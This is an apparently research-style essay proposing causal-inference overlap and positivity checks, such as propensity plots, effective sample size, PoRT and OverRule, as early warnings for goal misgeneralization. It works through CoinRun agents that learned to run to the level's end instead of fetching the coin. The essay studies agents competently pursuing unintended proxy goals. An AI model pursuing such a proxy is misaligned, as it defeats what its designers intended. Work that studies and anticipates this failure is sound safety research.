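# Overlap and positivity diagnostics as early warnings for goal misgeneralization

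## Goals that training data cannot tell apart

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's behaviour towards whatever earns reward. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin, and there was no other reward. A program generated the levels, so the terrain varied widely, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

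The agents could still play the game, and the coin had some influence on where they went, since they missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. But the end of the level clearly influenced them more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this example to explain how an AI system can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

Anyone could have spotted the fault before training began, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every CoinRun training level. In causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with estimating effects from data, a similar gap is called missing overlap, and there are routine checks for it. Whether those checks could flag a training set like CoinRun's in advance is an open question.

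### Wrong goal or lost skill

The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue, which in this example is reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training, such as going to the right-hand end. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system is pursuing a goal. This has to be tested, because an agent that can no longer act competently also earns little reward.

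Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal definition of goal misgeneralization. It compares two probabilities of the path τ that an agent takes through a new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that pursue many possible rewards, and the second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over policies (rules for choosing actions) that do not aim at anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). The researchers computed both quantities in a small grid world. For a policy that kept walking to the square where the goal used to be, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999, the same as for a policy that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

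The researchers acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun they proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour and tested it against rivals. One rival goal was reaching the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. However, the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So even in this very simple game, more than one proxy fitted the training levels, and two parts of the same system learned different ones.

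*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. It requires that the system's behaviour in the new setting fits some goal other than the intended one, and that the system could still achieve the intended goal there with a little further tuning. In the paper's main example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order and the agent learns to follow it. If the agent's view is then turned upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. If the partner is instead replaced with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully around the obstacles and collects repeated penalties. The agent could observe those penalties, and the reward in training had been correct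 throughout.

In that game, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Following the bad partner scored well below zero, which is the main reason for treating the two failures separately. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual improvements can backfire. A planning system with a better model of its surroundings will make fewer mistakes, but if it is wrong about what is rewarding, it will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

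### Overlap

Suppose a hospital gives a new drug to every severely ill patient and to about half of its mildly ill patients. A statistician can compare treated and untreated patients among the mildly ill, but not among the severely ill, because there are no untreated ones. Ten times as many records collected under the same rule would still include no untreated, severely ill patients.

Overlap, also called positivity, requires every relevant kind of case to have a non-zero chance of appearing under each condition being compared. It is one of three assumptions that statisticians usually make when they estimate an effect from records instead of an experiment. *Three Routes to One Answer* (Karim, 2026) states all three with little notation. Let A be 1 for a patient who gets the drug and 0 for one who does not, let X be the patient's measured features, and let Y be the outcome. Each patient has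 two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, but the records show only one of them.

- Consistency: the outcome on record is the potential outcome for the treatment the patient actually had. In symbols, Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0).
- Unconfoundedness (Karim uses the name exchangeability): among patients with the same measured features, those who got the drug and those who did not are alike in their potential outcomes. In symbols, Y(a) ⊥ A | X for a = 0 and 1, where ⊥ means "is independent of".
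- Positivity: 0 < g(X) < 1, where g(X) = P(A = 1 | X) is the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given the measured features.

If all three hold, the average effect of the drug, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], equals E[E(Y | A = 1, X) − E(Y | A = 0, X)]. This is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated patients of each kind, averaged over the kinds. In the hospital, no severe patients went untreated, so there is no data for their second term. A statistical model will still produce a number for it, but as Karim points out, that number is extrapolation, and no refinement of the method can supply the missing comparison.

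Karim also notes that positivity is the only one of the three that researchers can partly check with data. This is a large part of its appeal as a warning sign. Neglecting it also affects results in practice. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* describes a comparison of two drugs for multiple sclerosis, natalizumab and fingolimod. Including patients from the years before fingolimod became available, who could not have received it, moved the results further from the main analysis than any other choice the researchers tried.

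### The coin as a treatment

CoinRun fits the same scheme if the "patients" are places. Take as the unit a place in a level that the agent could head for, and give each place two yes/no features: it has the coin or it does not, and it is the right-hand end or it is not. The coin plays the part of the drug, being the right-hand end plays the part of the patient's condition, and reward is the outcome. Langosco and colleagues did not describe their levels this way, and the mapping is an analogy, not a published result. The training levels then look like this:

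| | Is the right-hand end | Is not the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Has the coin | One place in every level, reward 10 | No cases |
| Has no coin | No cases | Every other place, reward 0 |

Two of the four cells are empty. The propensity score is the probability that a place has the coin, given whether that place is the end. It is 1 for the end and 0 for everywhere else, so positivity fails completely.

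Because two cells are empty, the training levels don't determine how much of the reward comes from the coin and how much from the right-hand end. We can write the reward at a place as a + b·C + d·E, where C is 1 if the place has the coin and E is 1 if it is the right-hand end, and both are otherwise 0. The bottom-right cell gives a = 0, and the top-left cell then gives b + d = 10. The intended goal (b = 10, d = 0) and the proxy goal (b = 0, d = 10) both fit, as does any mixture of the two. More levels of the same kind would only repeat these two equations. A level with the coin somewhere else fills both empty cells, since it contains a coin away from the end (worth 10) and an end without a coin (worth 0), so b must be 10 and d must be 0. A small share of such levels made a large difference in Langosco and colleagues' experiments. Without them, which of the fitting solutions a system learns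 depends on the learner's built-in biases and on chance.

The same researchers ran a maze experiment that also fits the table, with colour and shape as the two features. In training the target was always a yellow diagonal line. At test the maze held a red line and a yellow gem, the two missing combinations, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was the wrong goal depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things. Empty cells show that the training data cannot tell two goals apart, but a person still has to say which one was intended.

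Other cases fit less well, such as a game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent earns reward for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had the reverse. At test, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A table of places would have missed this problem, because training contained plenty of places with only a key and plenty with only a chest. No training level had keys to spare, so the unit here has to be the whole situation rather than the place.

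*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) classifies individual levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount of reward, C. The definition is deliberately asymmetric. It depends on whether training in a level gives any signal against pursuing the proxy goal, not on whether pursuing the intended goal would do badly by the proxy. In the paper's example, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner of a maze, and the proxy goal is to go to that corner.

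The distinguishing share, α, is the fraction of training situations that are distinguishing, and β is the corresponding fraction in deployment. The dangerous case has α near 0 and β near 1. In the original CoinRun training levels, α is 0.

The distinguishing share and the table of places are related measures, but they can disagree. A coin on the route to the right-hand end fills the cell for "coin, not the end", yet an agent that ignores the coin and runs right will collect it anyway and lose nothing. Counting moved coins would then overstate how well the training set separates the goals. When the two measures disagree, the distinguishing share is the better guide, because it reflects how much an agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal. It is also harder to compute, because it requires working out what the best policies for each goal would do.

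*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general statement. It defines goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals have exactly the same set of best policies under every distribution used in training. It proves that if two such goals diverge badly somewhere outside training, and the training method does not favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows that training does not rule out this outcome, but gives no probability for it.

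### Confounding is a different fault

People often say the coin and the right-hand end were "confounded". In experimental design, two factors are confounded if the experiment never varies them separately. The word means something else in causal inference, and the difference matters because the two problems have different solutions.

A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If severely ill patients are more likely to get a drug and also more likely to die, the drug can look harmful even if it helps. As long as some patients at every level of severity get the drug and some don't, we can correct for this by recording severity and comparing patients who are equally ill. A version of CoinRun could have the same problem. Suppose the game gave a bonus for finishing any level with a blue sky, and blue-sky levels had the coin at the right-hand end more often than other levels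 did. Levels with the coin at the end would then have higher average rewards, even though the coin's position didn't affect the reward. All four cells of the table would contain cases, and comparing levels with the same sky would remove the false association.

When overlap is missing, some kinds of cases are absent from the data, and extra measurement cannot supply them. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* points out that data without positivity cannot support valid causal conclusions even when there is no confounding. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a real example, a study of when HIV patients should start antiretroviral drugs. Treatment depended only on whether a patient's count of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that fight infection, was below 200 per microlitre. No hidden factor could affect treatment once the count was known, so unconfoundedness holds automatically.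 But overlap fails for every patient, since the propensity score is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

CoinRun has the same structure. Its designers wrote the reward rule, so there is no hidden cause of reward, and a place has the coin exactly when it is the right-hand end of the level. The HIV researchers could still estimate the effect of treatment at the threshold, because patients just below it closely resemble patients just above it and the two groups can be compared. That only works if everything except the treatment changes smoothly as the count crosses 200. CoinRun doesn't meet this condition, because the coin and the end of the level arrive at the same spot.

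Fixing one fault can worsen the other. Measuring more features of each case usually makes unconfoundedness more believable, since fewer common causes stay hidden. But the same textbook, drawing on work by D'Amour and colleagues, points out that it also makes overlap less believable, because the extra features make it easier to predict which treatment a case got. Someone who diagnosed CoinRun as confounded and logged more about every level would make no progress, and might well find more empty cells.

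### What an early warning would have to do

An early warning has to rely on what people know before deployment. Ideally, it would need only the level generator, the reward rule, the type of learner and the training schedule, which are known before training, when the levels are still easy to change. Moving the coin and watching the trained agent run past it is a good test of that agent, but it comes after training and requires someone to have already guessed the problem.

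In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, using more than 100 training pipelines, and then offered each agent a choice between two objects in 276 pairings. The task is to predict, from a description of an agent's training pipeline alone, how often it will choose each object. They score a prediction by its distance from the observed frequencies. An overlap check would make a much cruder forecast, perhaps just "at risk" or "not at risk", but it should still be scored in a similar way.

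The forecast also has to be right more often than a guess, and this may be the harder requirement. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization needs training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They add that both conditions are easy to meet, since nearly every real task calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. If that is right, a check that looks for any empty cell will find one in almost every training set. Suppose 30 out of 100 training sets lead to misgeneralization. A check that flags all 100 catches every failure but is correct only 30 times, which is no better than knowing the base rate. To be useful, the check would have to score those 30 higher than the other 70.

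Training data alone also cannot show whether a learner will fail in deployment. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) describes a simulation that keeps the training distribution fixed and changes only the test data. The learner relies on the shortcut to the same degree each time, but whether it fails depends on the test data. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that has learned to run right still reaches the coin as long as coins stay at the right-hand end. A check on training data therefore supports only a conditional forecast, that the agent can be expected to follow the wrong goal if deployment separates the two. Estimating the probability of failure also requires an estimate of β, how often deployment will separate them.

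Some published evidence links missing overlap to bad generalization in alignment work. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment on reward models, which learn to predict which of several answers people will prefer. When the type of prompt completely determined the objective behind people's preferences, three different models did well on new examples that kept to the pattern, but all scored just under 55% on examples that broke it. Accuracy on the pattern-breaking examples rose as the link between prompt type and objective loosened. This is encouraging, but a reward model that predicts badly differs considerably from an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

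Researchers have also applied propensity scores to machine-learning datasets, for a different purpose. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) uses them to check whether two collections of data are similar enough to compare. In one test, on TREC and Enron emails, classifiers told the collections apart with scores near 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so there was too little overlap to support the comparison. The tools can therefore be used on data of this kind, but searches of the literature up to late 2026 turned up no study that used a propensity-style check on a training set to predict whether the trained system would misgeneralize, and then counted how often the prediction was right.

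## How causal inference checks for overlap

Statisticians check for overlap by using each case's other measured features to predict which treatment it received. If the prediction is always right, cases with the same features never received different treatments, and there is nothing to compare. If the features don't help at all, the treatment might as well have been assigned at random. Most datasets fall in between, with good overlap for some kinds of cases and little or none for others.

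### Structural and practical violations

A structural violation is a combination that cannot occur. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives examples from stroke care. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, and patients without a blockage in a large vessel are not eligible for a procedure to remove the clot. A practical violation is a combination that is possible but missing or rare in the sample. More data will usually fill a practical gap but can never fill a structural one. Bao and Schomaker (2025) use these two names in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, while other researchers call the violations deterministic and random.

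A cell that is empty by chance looks the same as one that is empty because the combination cannot occur, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the data arose. In *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses*, Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) searched data on 6,224 university students for subgroups in which almost nobody was highly religious, and found 14. One was a group of 57 students who had experienced violence in childhood and whose parents both had below-average education. Only 2% of them were highly religious. The researchers judged that this was probably due to chance, because people can be highly religious whatever their parents' education.

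When a program generates the training data, the program itself is better evidence than a sample of its output. CoinRun's original generator always put the coin at the right-hand end, so the violation is structural. A generator that moved the coin in one level out of 1,000 would have no structural violation, but a sample of 1,000 levels from it would contain no moved coin about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power 1,000). In those cases, a check on the sample alone could not distinguish the two generators. Designers can also repair a structural gap by rewriting the generator, which a researcher working from old medical records can't do.

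### Propensity plots and score windows

The most common check is a plot of propensity scores by group. The analyst fits a model, such as a logistic regression or a random forest, that predicts treatment from the other features. The analyst uses it to estimate a propensity score for every case, then plots the distribution of scores separately for treated and untreated cases. If overlap is good, the two curves cover the same range and neither is concentrated near 0 or 1.

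Karim works through two examples. The first uses data on 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit, to estimate how much weight people gain after quitting. The estimated probability of quitting ranged from 0.044 to 0.759, and the curves for quitters and non-quitters almost coincided. The second uses a well-known job-training dataset, in which the curves barely overlapped. Restricting the analysis to the region of overlap would have discarded 84–89% of the sample.

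Two people can read the same plot differently, so Karim also recommends reporting the share of scores that fall outside a window chosen in advance. For the smokers, the window was 0.025 to 0.975, and no scores fell outside it. The share is easy to compute and compare across datasets, but it depends on the fitted model and the chosen window.

### Standardised mean differences

Another routine check takes one feature at a time and compares its average in the two groups. The standardised mean difference is

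|mean among treated − mean among untreated| ÷ √((variance among treated + variance among untreated) / 2).

Analysts usually call a feature unbalanced if its standardized mean difference exceeds 0.1. Shimoni, Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition*, describe this threshold as customary and arbitrary. The formula also varies. Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, add the two variances without halving the sum, which makes every value smaller by a factor of √2.

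The standardised mean difference is an unreliable overlap check because it measures imbalance, and imbalanced groups can still overlap. Suppose half of all patients are old, and doctors give a drug to 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones. The standardised mean difference for old age is 1.5, fifteen times the usual threshold. Yet patients in both age groups have at least a 20% chance of getting the drug and at least a 20% chance of not getting it, so it is easy to compare treated and untreated patients within each age group.

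Features can also look better balanced even when positivity appears to be violated. Shimoni and colleagues studied 121,915 people with rheumatoid arthritis, using 263 features to predict who received a particular class of drug. After they improved their propensity model and reweighted the data, the averages of most features matched better between the two groups. But the model gave many of the treated patients a propensity of 1, which means they belonged to a group in which virtually everyone got the drug. The researchers recognised this as an apparent positivity violation from the propensity plot and from how easily the model separated the two groups.

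### Extreme weights and effective sample size

Many methods correct for differences between groups by weighting each case by the inverse of the probability of the treatment it received. A treated case gets weight 1/g(X) and an untreated case gets 1/(1 − g(X)), where g(X) is the propensity score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that when the score is close to 0 or 1, a few participants can receive enormous weights and dominate the result. Karavani, Bak and Shimoni (2019), in *A discriminative approach for finding and characterizing positivity violations using decision trees*, give the example of a dataset with 10,000 untreated people over 60 and one treated person in that age group, who then gets a weight of about 10,000.

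Looking at the largest weights is therefore itself a check for overlap. The effective sample size summarizes all the weights as the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information. The usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each case. If 100 cases all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. If one of them has weight 100 and the other 99 have weight 1, it falls to about 4.

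*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) combines two sets of weights, one for who received which treatment at the start and one for who later dropped out of the comparison. Computing the effective sample size under each set alone shows which set causes most of the reduction in sample size. In one analysis, the effective sample size was only about 25–35% of the original number, even though the cohort had already been restricted to improve overlap.

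Effective sample size can miss a complete lack of overlap, however, which is the fault that matters most in CoinRun. Suppose the hospital that treats all its severely ill patients and half of its mildly ill ones has 100 of each. The severe patients all have propensity 1 and weight 1, and the mild patients have propensity 0.5 and weight 2. The sum of the weights is 300 and the sum of their squares is 500, so the effective sample size is 180 out of 200, or 90%. It is this high even though the severe patients, who are half of the total, have no untreated patients to be compared with. A kind of case that is rare in one group gets a large weight there, but if it is completely absent, there is no case to receive that weight.

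Adding up the weights in each group reveals the lack of overlap. With correct propensity scores and full overlap, each total should be roughly the size of the whole sample. In the hospital example, the weights add up to 200 for the treated patients but only 100 for the untreated ones, because every severely ill patient was treated.

### Why a clean plot does not prove overlap

Karavani and colleagues constructed a dataset with two features in which treated and untreated cases overlap everywhere except where both features are positive. That region contains only treated cases. Each feature looks well balanced by itself, so checking one feature at a time misses the gap. A propensity plot reveals it, but the researchers warn that such a plot can miss other gaps. A propensity score reduces many features to a single number, so two quite different regions can have the same score, and the plot can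 show more overlap than there is in the data.

Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021) reject this criticism in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*. They point to the proven result that cases with the same propensity score can be compared fairly even if their features differ. They are right about the true score, which is exactly 1 in a region where everyone received the treatment and below 1 in any region with a mixture of treatments. But analysts have only an estimated score, and a model that is too simple can hide a gap by averaging across regions.

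A hypothetical version of CoinRun shows how badly overlap can fail. Suppose the designers notice that the coin is always on the right and decide to vary it. Every level now has two possible coin positions, one at each end. Half the levels are set by day, with the coin at the right end, and half by night, with the coin at the left end.

We can treat each position as a case, with "has the coin" as the treatment and "right-hand end" and "daytime" as the features. Half the positions at each end have the coin, as do half the daytime positions and half the night-time ones. A logistic regression that adds up the separate effects of the two features will therefore give every position a score of 0.5. The two curves in the plot coincide, no score falls outside any window, both standardised mean differences are 0, every weight is 2, and the effective sample size is 100%.

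Yet overlap fails everywhere, because end and time of day together determine where the coin is. An agent could earn full reward by learning to go right by day and left by night. A model that allowed the two features to interact would give every position a score of 0 or 1, which would expose the problem. Karim therefore calls a one-dimensional plot reassuring but not conclusive. A clean plot is evidence only that no gap appeared with this particular model and these features.

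Flexible models can also make overlap look worse than it is. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes a text simulation in which the true propensities were well balanced, but irrelevant words pushed the estimates towards 0 and 1. This problem grows with the number of features.

### Searching for empty subgroups

A propensity plot can show that overlap is poor without showing which cases are responsible. Tree-based searches are meant to show both. A decision tree splits the data using the yes/no question about one feature that best separates treated from untreated cases, then splits each part in the same way. The final groups are called leaves. A leaf that contains only treated or only untreated cases is a possible gap, and the questions leading to it describe the gap in words, such as "over 60, with no previous surgery".

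Without limits, a tree would keep splitting until every case had its own leaf, and every leaf would look like a violation. Karavani and colleagues therefore restrict the tree's growth, choosing settings that predict well on cases the tree has not seen. They also grow a forest of trees on random resamples of the data and count how often each case lands in a one-sided leaf. A gap that shows up in only a few trees is probably a fluke, while one that shows up in most of them is consistent, although it could still be an accident of the original sample. When they ran the method on the smoking data, they found no consistent gap.

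Danelian, Foucher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of in-sample positivity violations using regression trees*, wanted subgroups that doctors could interpret, so their algorithm, PoRT, starts small:

1. It builds one tree for each feature separately.
2. It flags any group that contains at least 5% of the sample and in which fewer than 5% of people received one of the treatments.
3. It sets aside the features that produced a flag and builds a tree for every pair of the remaining ones. By default it stops there, because violations that need three or more features to describe may not correspond to any real practice.

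The researchers tried PoRT on four published medical studies. In a study of barbiturates for 1,088 patients with brain injuries, it flagged nine subgroups, six of which made clinical sense. For example, doctors rarely gave barbiturates to patients who did not have raised pressure inside the skull. The first round of trees narrowly missed this, because 5.1% of those patients had received the drug and the cut-off was 5%. The algorithm found the pattern only when it combined that feature with others.

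Danelian and colleagues also compared the flagged patients with those a score window would exclude. In the brain-injury study, more than 25% of the patients in the removed subgroups had propensity scores above 0.05. In a study of kidney transplants, more than half of the removed patients had scores below 0.95. A window of 0.05 to 0.95 would have kept these patients. The disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the window was wrong, because the subgroup method uses a group's average treatment rate, while the window uses each patient's score. A subgroup with an average treatment rate below 5% can still contain individuals whose other features made treatment fairly likely. In the brain-injury study, scores within the removed subgroups ran as high as 0.327, and someone with that score may well have had comparable patients in the other treatment group.

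Wolf and colleagues combine a plot of propensity scores with a decision tree. They sort the scores into 100 narrow bins, find the bins that contain only one group, and test whether chance could explain the other group's absence, correcting for the number of tests. The tree then turns the remaining violations into readable rules. To test the method, they took data from a company's email campaign and deleted the emailed customers whose profiles were between 1,500 and 1,800 days old and who had gone fewer than 50 days since their last email. The method recovered this segment. Creating a known gap is a good way to test any of these tools, and it would be easy to do with a level generator.

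Trees would have difficulty with the day-and-night version of CoinRun, though, because they split on one feature at a time. Neither "is this the right-hand end?" nor "is it daytime?" separates the groups on its own, so a tree may stop before the second split, which would reveal the gap. The method of Ter-Minassian and colleagues always splits on the feature with the largest standardised mean difference and stops when that difference is small. Here both differences are zero, so it would never make the first split. A table of all four combinations would reveal the gap immediately, but the number of cells doubles with every yes/no feature.

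### OverRule

Most of these methods look for where overlap fails. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) describes OverRule, an algorithm that finds where overlap holds and states the answer as a short list of rules. The researchers wanted doctors and policy makers to be able to read the rules and judge whether a study applied to a new patient.

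Their definition of overlap has two parts. The first is the support set, S, which describes the kinds of cases the study contains. It is the smallest region of the feature space that holds at least a chosen share of the cases:

S = the region C with the smallest volume V(C) such that P(C) ≥ s.

Here s is the support level, for example 0.98. Setting it slightly below 1 leaves out isolated outliers. Statisticians call a region like S a minimum-volume set.

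The second part is the bounded-propensity set, B. It contains every point x at which each treatment t has more than some minimum probability ε:

B = {x : P(T = t | X = x) > ε for every treatment t}.

A common rule of thumb is ε = 0.1. A case must satisfy both conditions to be in the overlap set, O = S ∩ B.

B alone is not enough, because a propensity model will score any combination of features, including ones that nobody in the study had, and that score may be moderate. A comparison of OverRule with an earlier method, MaxBox, illustrates this using the classic iris dataset. The task was to find the overlap between two species from measurements of the flowers. MaxBox draws the largest suitable box around cases with moderate propensities, and its box included several flowers of a third species that was not in the data. OverRule also requires cases to lie within the support of the data, which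 is meant to prevent this.

The algorithm has three steps.

1. It learns rules for the support set. To do this, it scatters artificial points evenly through the feature space and searches for a rule that covers at least the share s of the real cases and as few of the artificial points as possible. The fraction of artificial points inside a region is an estimate of its volume, so this finds a small region that still contains nearly all the data.
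2. It fits a propensity model to the cases inside that region and labels each case according to whether every treatment has an estimated probability above ε. Any type of model will do.
3. It learns a second set of rules that covers most of the cases with that label and as few of the others as possible. The estimated overlap set consists of the cases that satisfy both sets of rules.

The Boolean rules combine simple conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A typical rule is "(under 30 and female) or married". Both rule-learning steps penalize each clause and each condition, which keeps the rules short. For yes/no features, Oberst and colleagues prove a bound on how far the support rules can fall short of the share they are supposed to cover. The bound shrinks as the number of cases grows and depends on the number of features only through its logarithm.

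The researchers tested OverRule on the job-training data, where a nearly correct answer is available. Everyone who received training had taken part in an experiment, so the experiment's participants mark out the region of overlap. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy inside and outside the region. A logistic regression scored 0.96, OverRule's rules based on that regression scored 0.88, and MaxBox scored 0.80. OverRule lost some accuracy compared with the regression but produced rules that people can read. One of the support rules, for instance, reflected that hardly anyone in the data had a high income and no degree.

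In a second application, the researchers looked for surgical patients who could plausibly receive either a high or a low dose of opioids. The rules covered 27% of the patients and had a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Two surgeons and a medical student found the rules easy to interpret and mostly consistent with their expectations, such as the importance of the type of surgery. Double negatives made the rules harder for them to interpret when they described patients outside the overlap set.

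The 0.90 figure measures how well the rules agree with the underlying propensity model, because nobody knew the true overlap set. If the model misses an interaction, as in the day-and-night example, the rules will repeat its mistake. Oberst and colleagues also leave open how well the method scales to many features.

### Treatments that come in amounts

All the checks so far assume a small number of distinct treatments. When a treatment is continuous, such as the concentration of a drug in the blood, overlap has to hold at every level of interest for every kind of patient. One approach is to call a level unsupported when its probability density, given the patient's features, falls below a fixed cut-off. But density depends on units, so no single cut-off works across studies. Switching from milligrams to micrograms, for example, divides the density by 1,000.

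Bao and Schomaker avoid this with the non-overlap ratio. For each combination of features l, they estimate the distribution of the treatment and find the values with the highest density that together make up a chosen share of it, usually 95%. These are the supported values, A(l). The non-overlap ratio at treatment level a is the proportion of the population for whom a is not among them:

τ(a) = P(a is not in A(L)).

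A ratio near 0 means that almost everyone could plausibly have had that treatment level, and a ratio near 1 means that almost nobody could. When researchers applied it to children in Zambia and Uganda taking the HIV drug efavirenz, support was good for concentrations between about 1 and 3.5 mg per litre. It was much weaker near 0 and above 3.5, partly because children's bodies clear the drug at very different speeds. The ratio's main advantage is that it measures support separately at each level, but if all treatment levels are equally likely, the choice of which 95% to call supported is arbitrary.

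*An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026) predicts the treatment from the other features, estimates the distribution of the prediction errors, and uses that distribution to calculate how likely each case was to receive a treatment within any given interval.

The position of the coin along a level is also a continuous quantity. In the original CoinRun training levels, τ is 0 at the right-hand end and 1 everywhere else. If the designers scattered the coin at random in 2% of levels, τ would not change, because the right-hand end would still account for 98% of the distribution and the 95% region would contain nothing else. A non-overlap ratio computed this way is therefore the same for a training set with a few moved coins as for one with none.

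### The checks applied to CoinRun

The following calculation is a constructed example, and not a published result. It simplifies CoinRun so that each level offers just two destinations. One of them has the coin and the other does not, and one of them is the right-hand end and the other is not. Both features are therefore perfectly balanced, since half of all destinations have the coin and half are the right-hand end. In a fraction α of levels the coin is away from the end. An agent that heads for the end in those levels misses the coin, so α is the distinguishing share. The four kinds of destination then have these shares:

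| | Is the right-hand end | Is not the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Has the coin | (1 − α)/2 | α/2 |
| Has no coin | α/2 | (1 − α)/2 |

With C (has the coin) and E (is the right-hand end) as before, the propensity score is (1 − α)/2 divided by 1/2, or 1 − α, at the right-hand end and α at the other destination.

The covariance of C and E is P(C = 1 and E = 1) − P(C = 1)·P(E = 1) = (1 − α)/2 − 1/4 = (1 − 2α)/4. Each feature has variance 1/4, so their correlation is 1 − 2α.

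For the effective sample size we can use overlap weights, which count each case by its probability of having been in the other group. A right-hand end with a coin had probability α of having no coin, so its weight is α. A destination that is neither the end nor the coin's location also gets weight α. The two rare kinds, a coin away from the end and an end without a coin, each get weight 1 − α. With N destinations in total:

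- Σw = N[(1 − α)·α + α·(1 − α)] = 2Nα(1 − α)
- Σw² = N[(1 − α)·α² + α·(1 − α)²] = Nα(1 − α)
- Effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 4Nα(1 − α)

The effective fraction is therefore 4α(1 − α). Ordinary regression gives the same number. If we estimate the separate contributions of the coin and the end to the reward, the correlation r between the coin and the end inflates the variance of each estimate by the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²). Here r = 1 − 2α, so 1 − r² = 1 − (1 − 2α)² = 4α(1 − α), and the effective fraction is the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor.

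For 10,000 levels, which contain 20,000 destinations, the results are as follows.

| Distinguishing share α | Propensity at the end / elsewhere | Correlation | Standardised mean difference | Effective fraction | Effective number of destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.998 | 31.6 | 0.004 | 80 |
| 1% | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.040 | 792 |
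| 2% | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 0.078 | 1,568 |
| 10% | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 0.360 | 7,200 |

At α = 0 every overlap weight is zero, so the formula gives 0/0, and the table shows the limit, which is 0. Inverse-probability weights give the same effective fraction as overlap weights for any α above zero, because in this example the two sets of weights differ only by a constant factor. But at exactly zero, every destination received the "treatment" it was certain to receive, so every inverse-probability weight is 1 and the effective sample size jumps to the full 20,000. An automated check that relied on effective sample size alone would give the original CoinRun training set a perfect score. Summing the weights would reveal the error, because the total in each group is 10,000 when it should be 20,000.

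The other checks all flag the original training set, but they differ in how large α must be to fix it. With Karim's window of 0.025 to 0.975, every destination falls outside at α = 2% and none does at 10%. PoRT's default cut-off of 5% gives the same results. Chatton and colleagues use PoRT with a cut-off that shrinks as the sample grows, 5/(√n · ln n). For 20,000 cases this is about 0.36%, so training sets with α of 1% or 2% would pass and only those with 0.1% or less would fail. OverRule's usual minimum of 0.1 excludes everything up to α = 2%, and α = 10% exactly equals that minimum. A standardised mean difference below 0.1 would require α above 47.5%, which means placing the coin almost without regard to the end.

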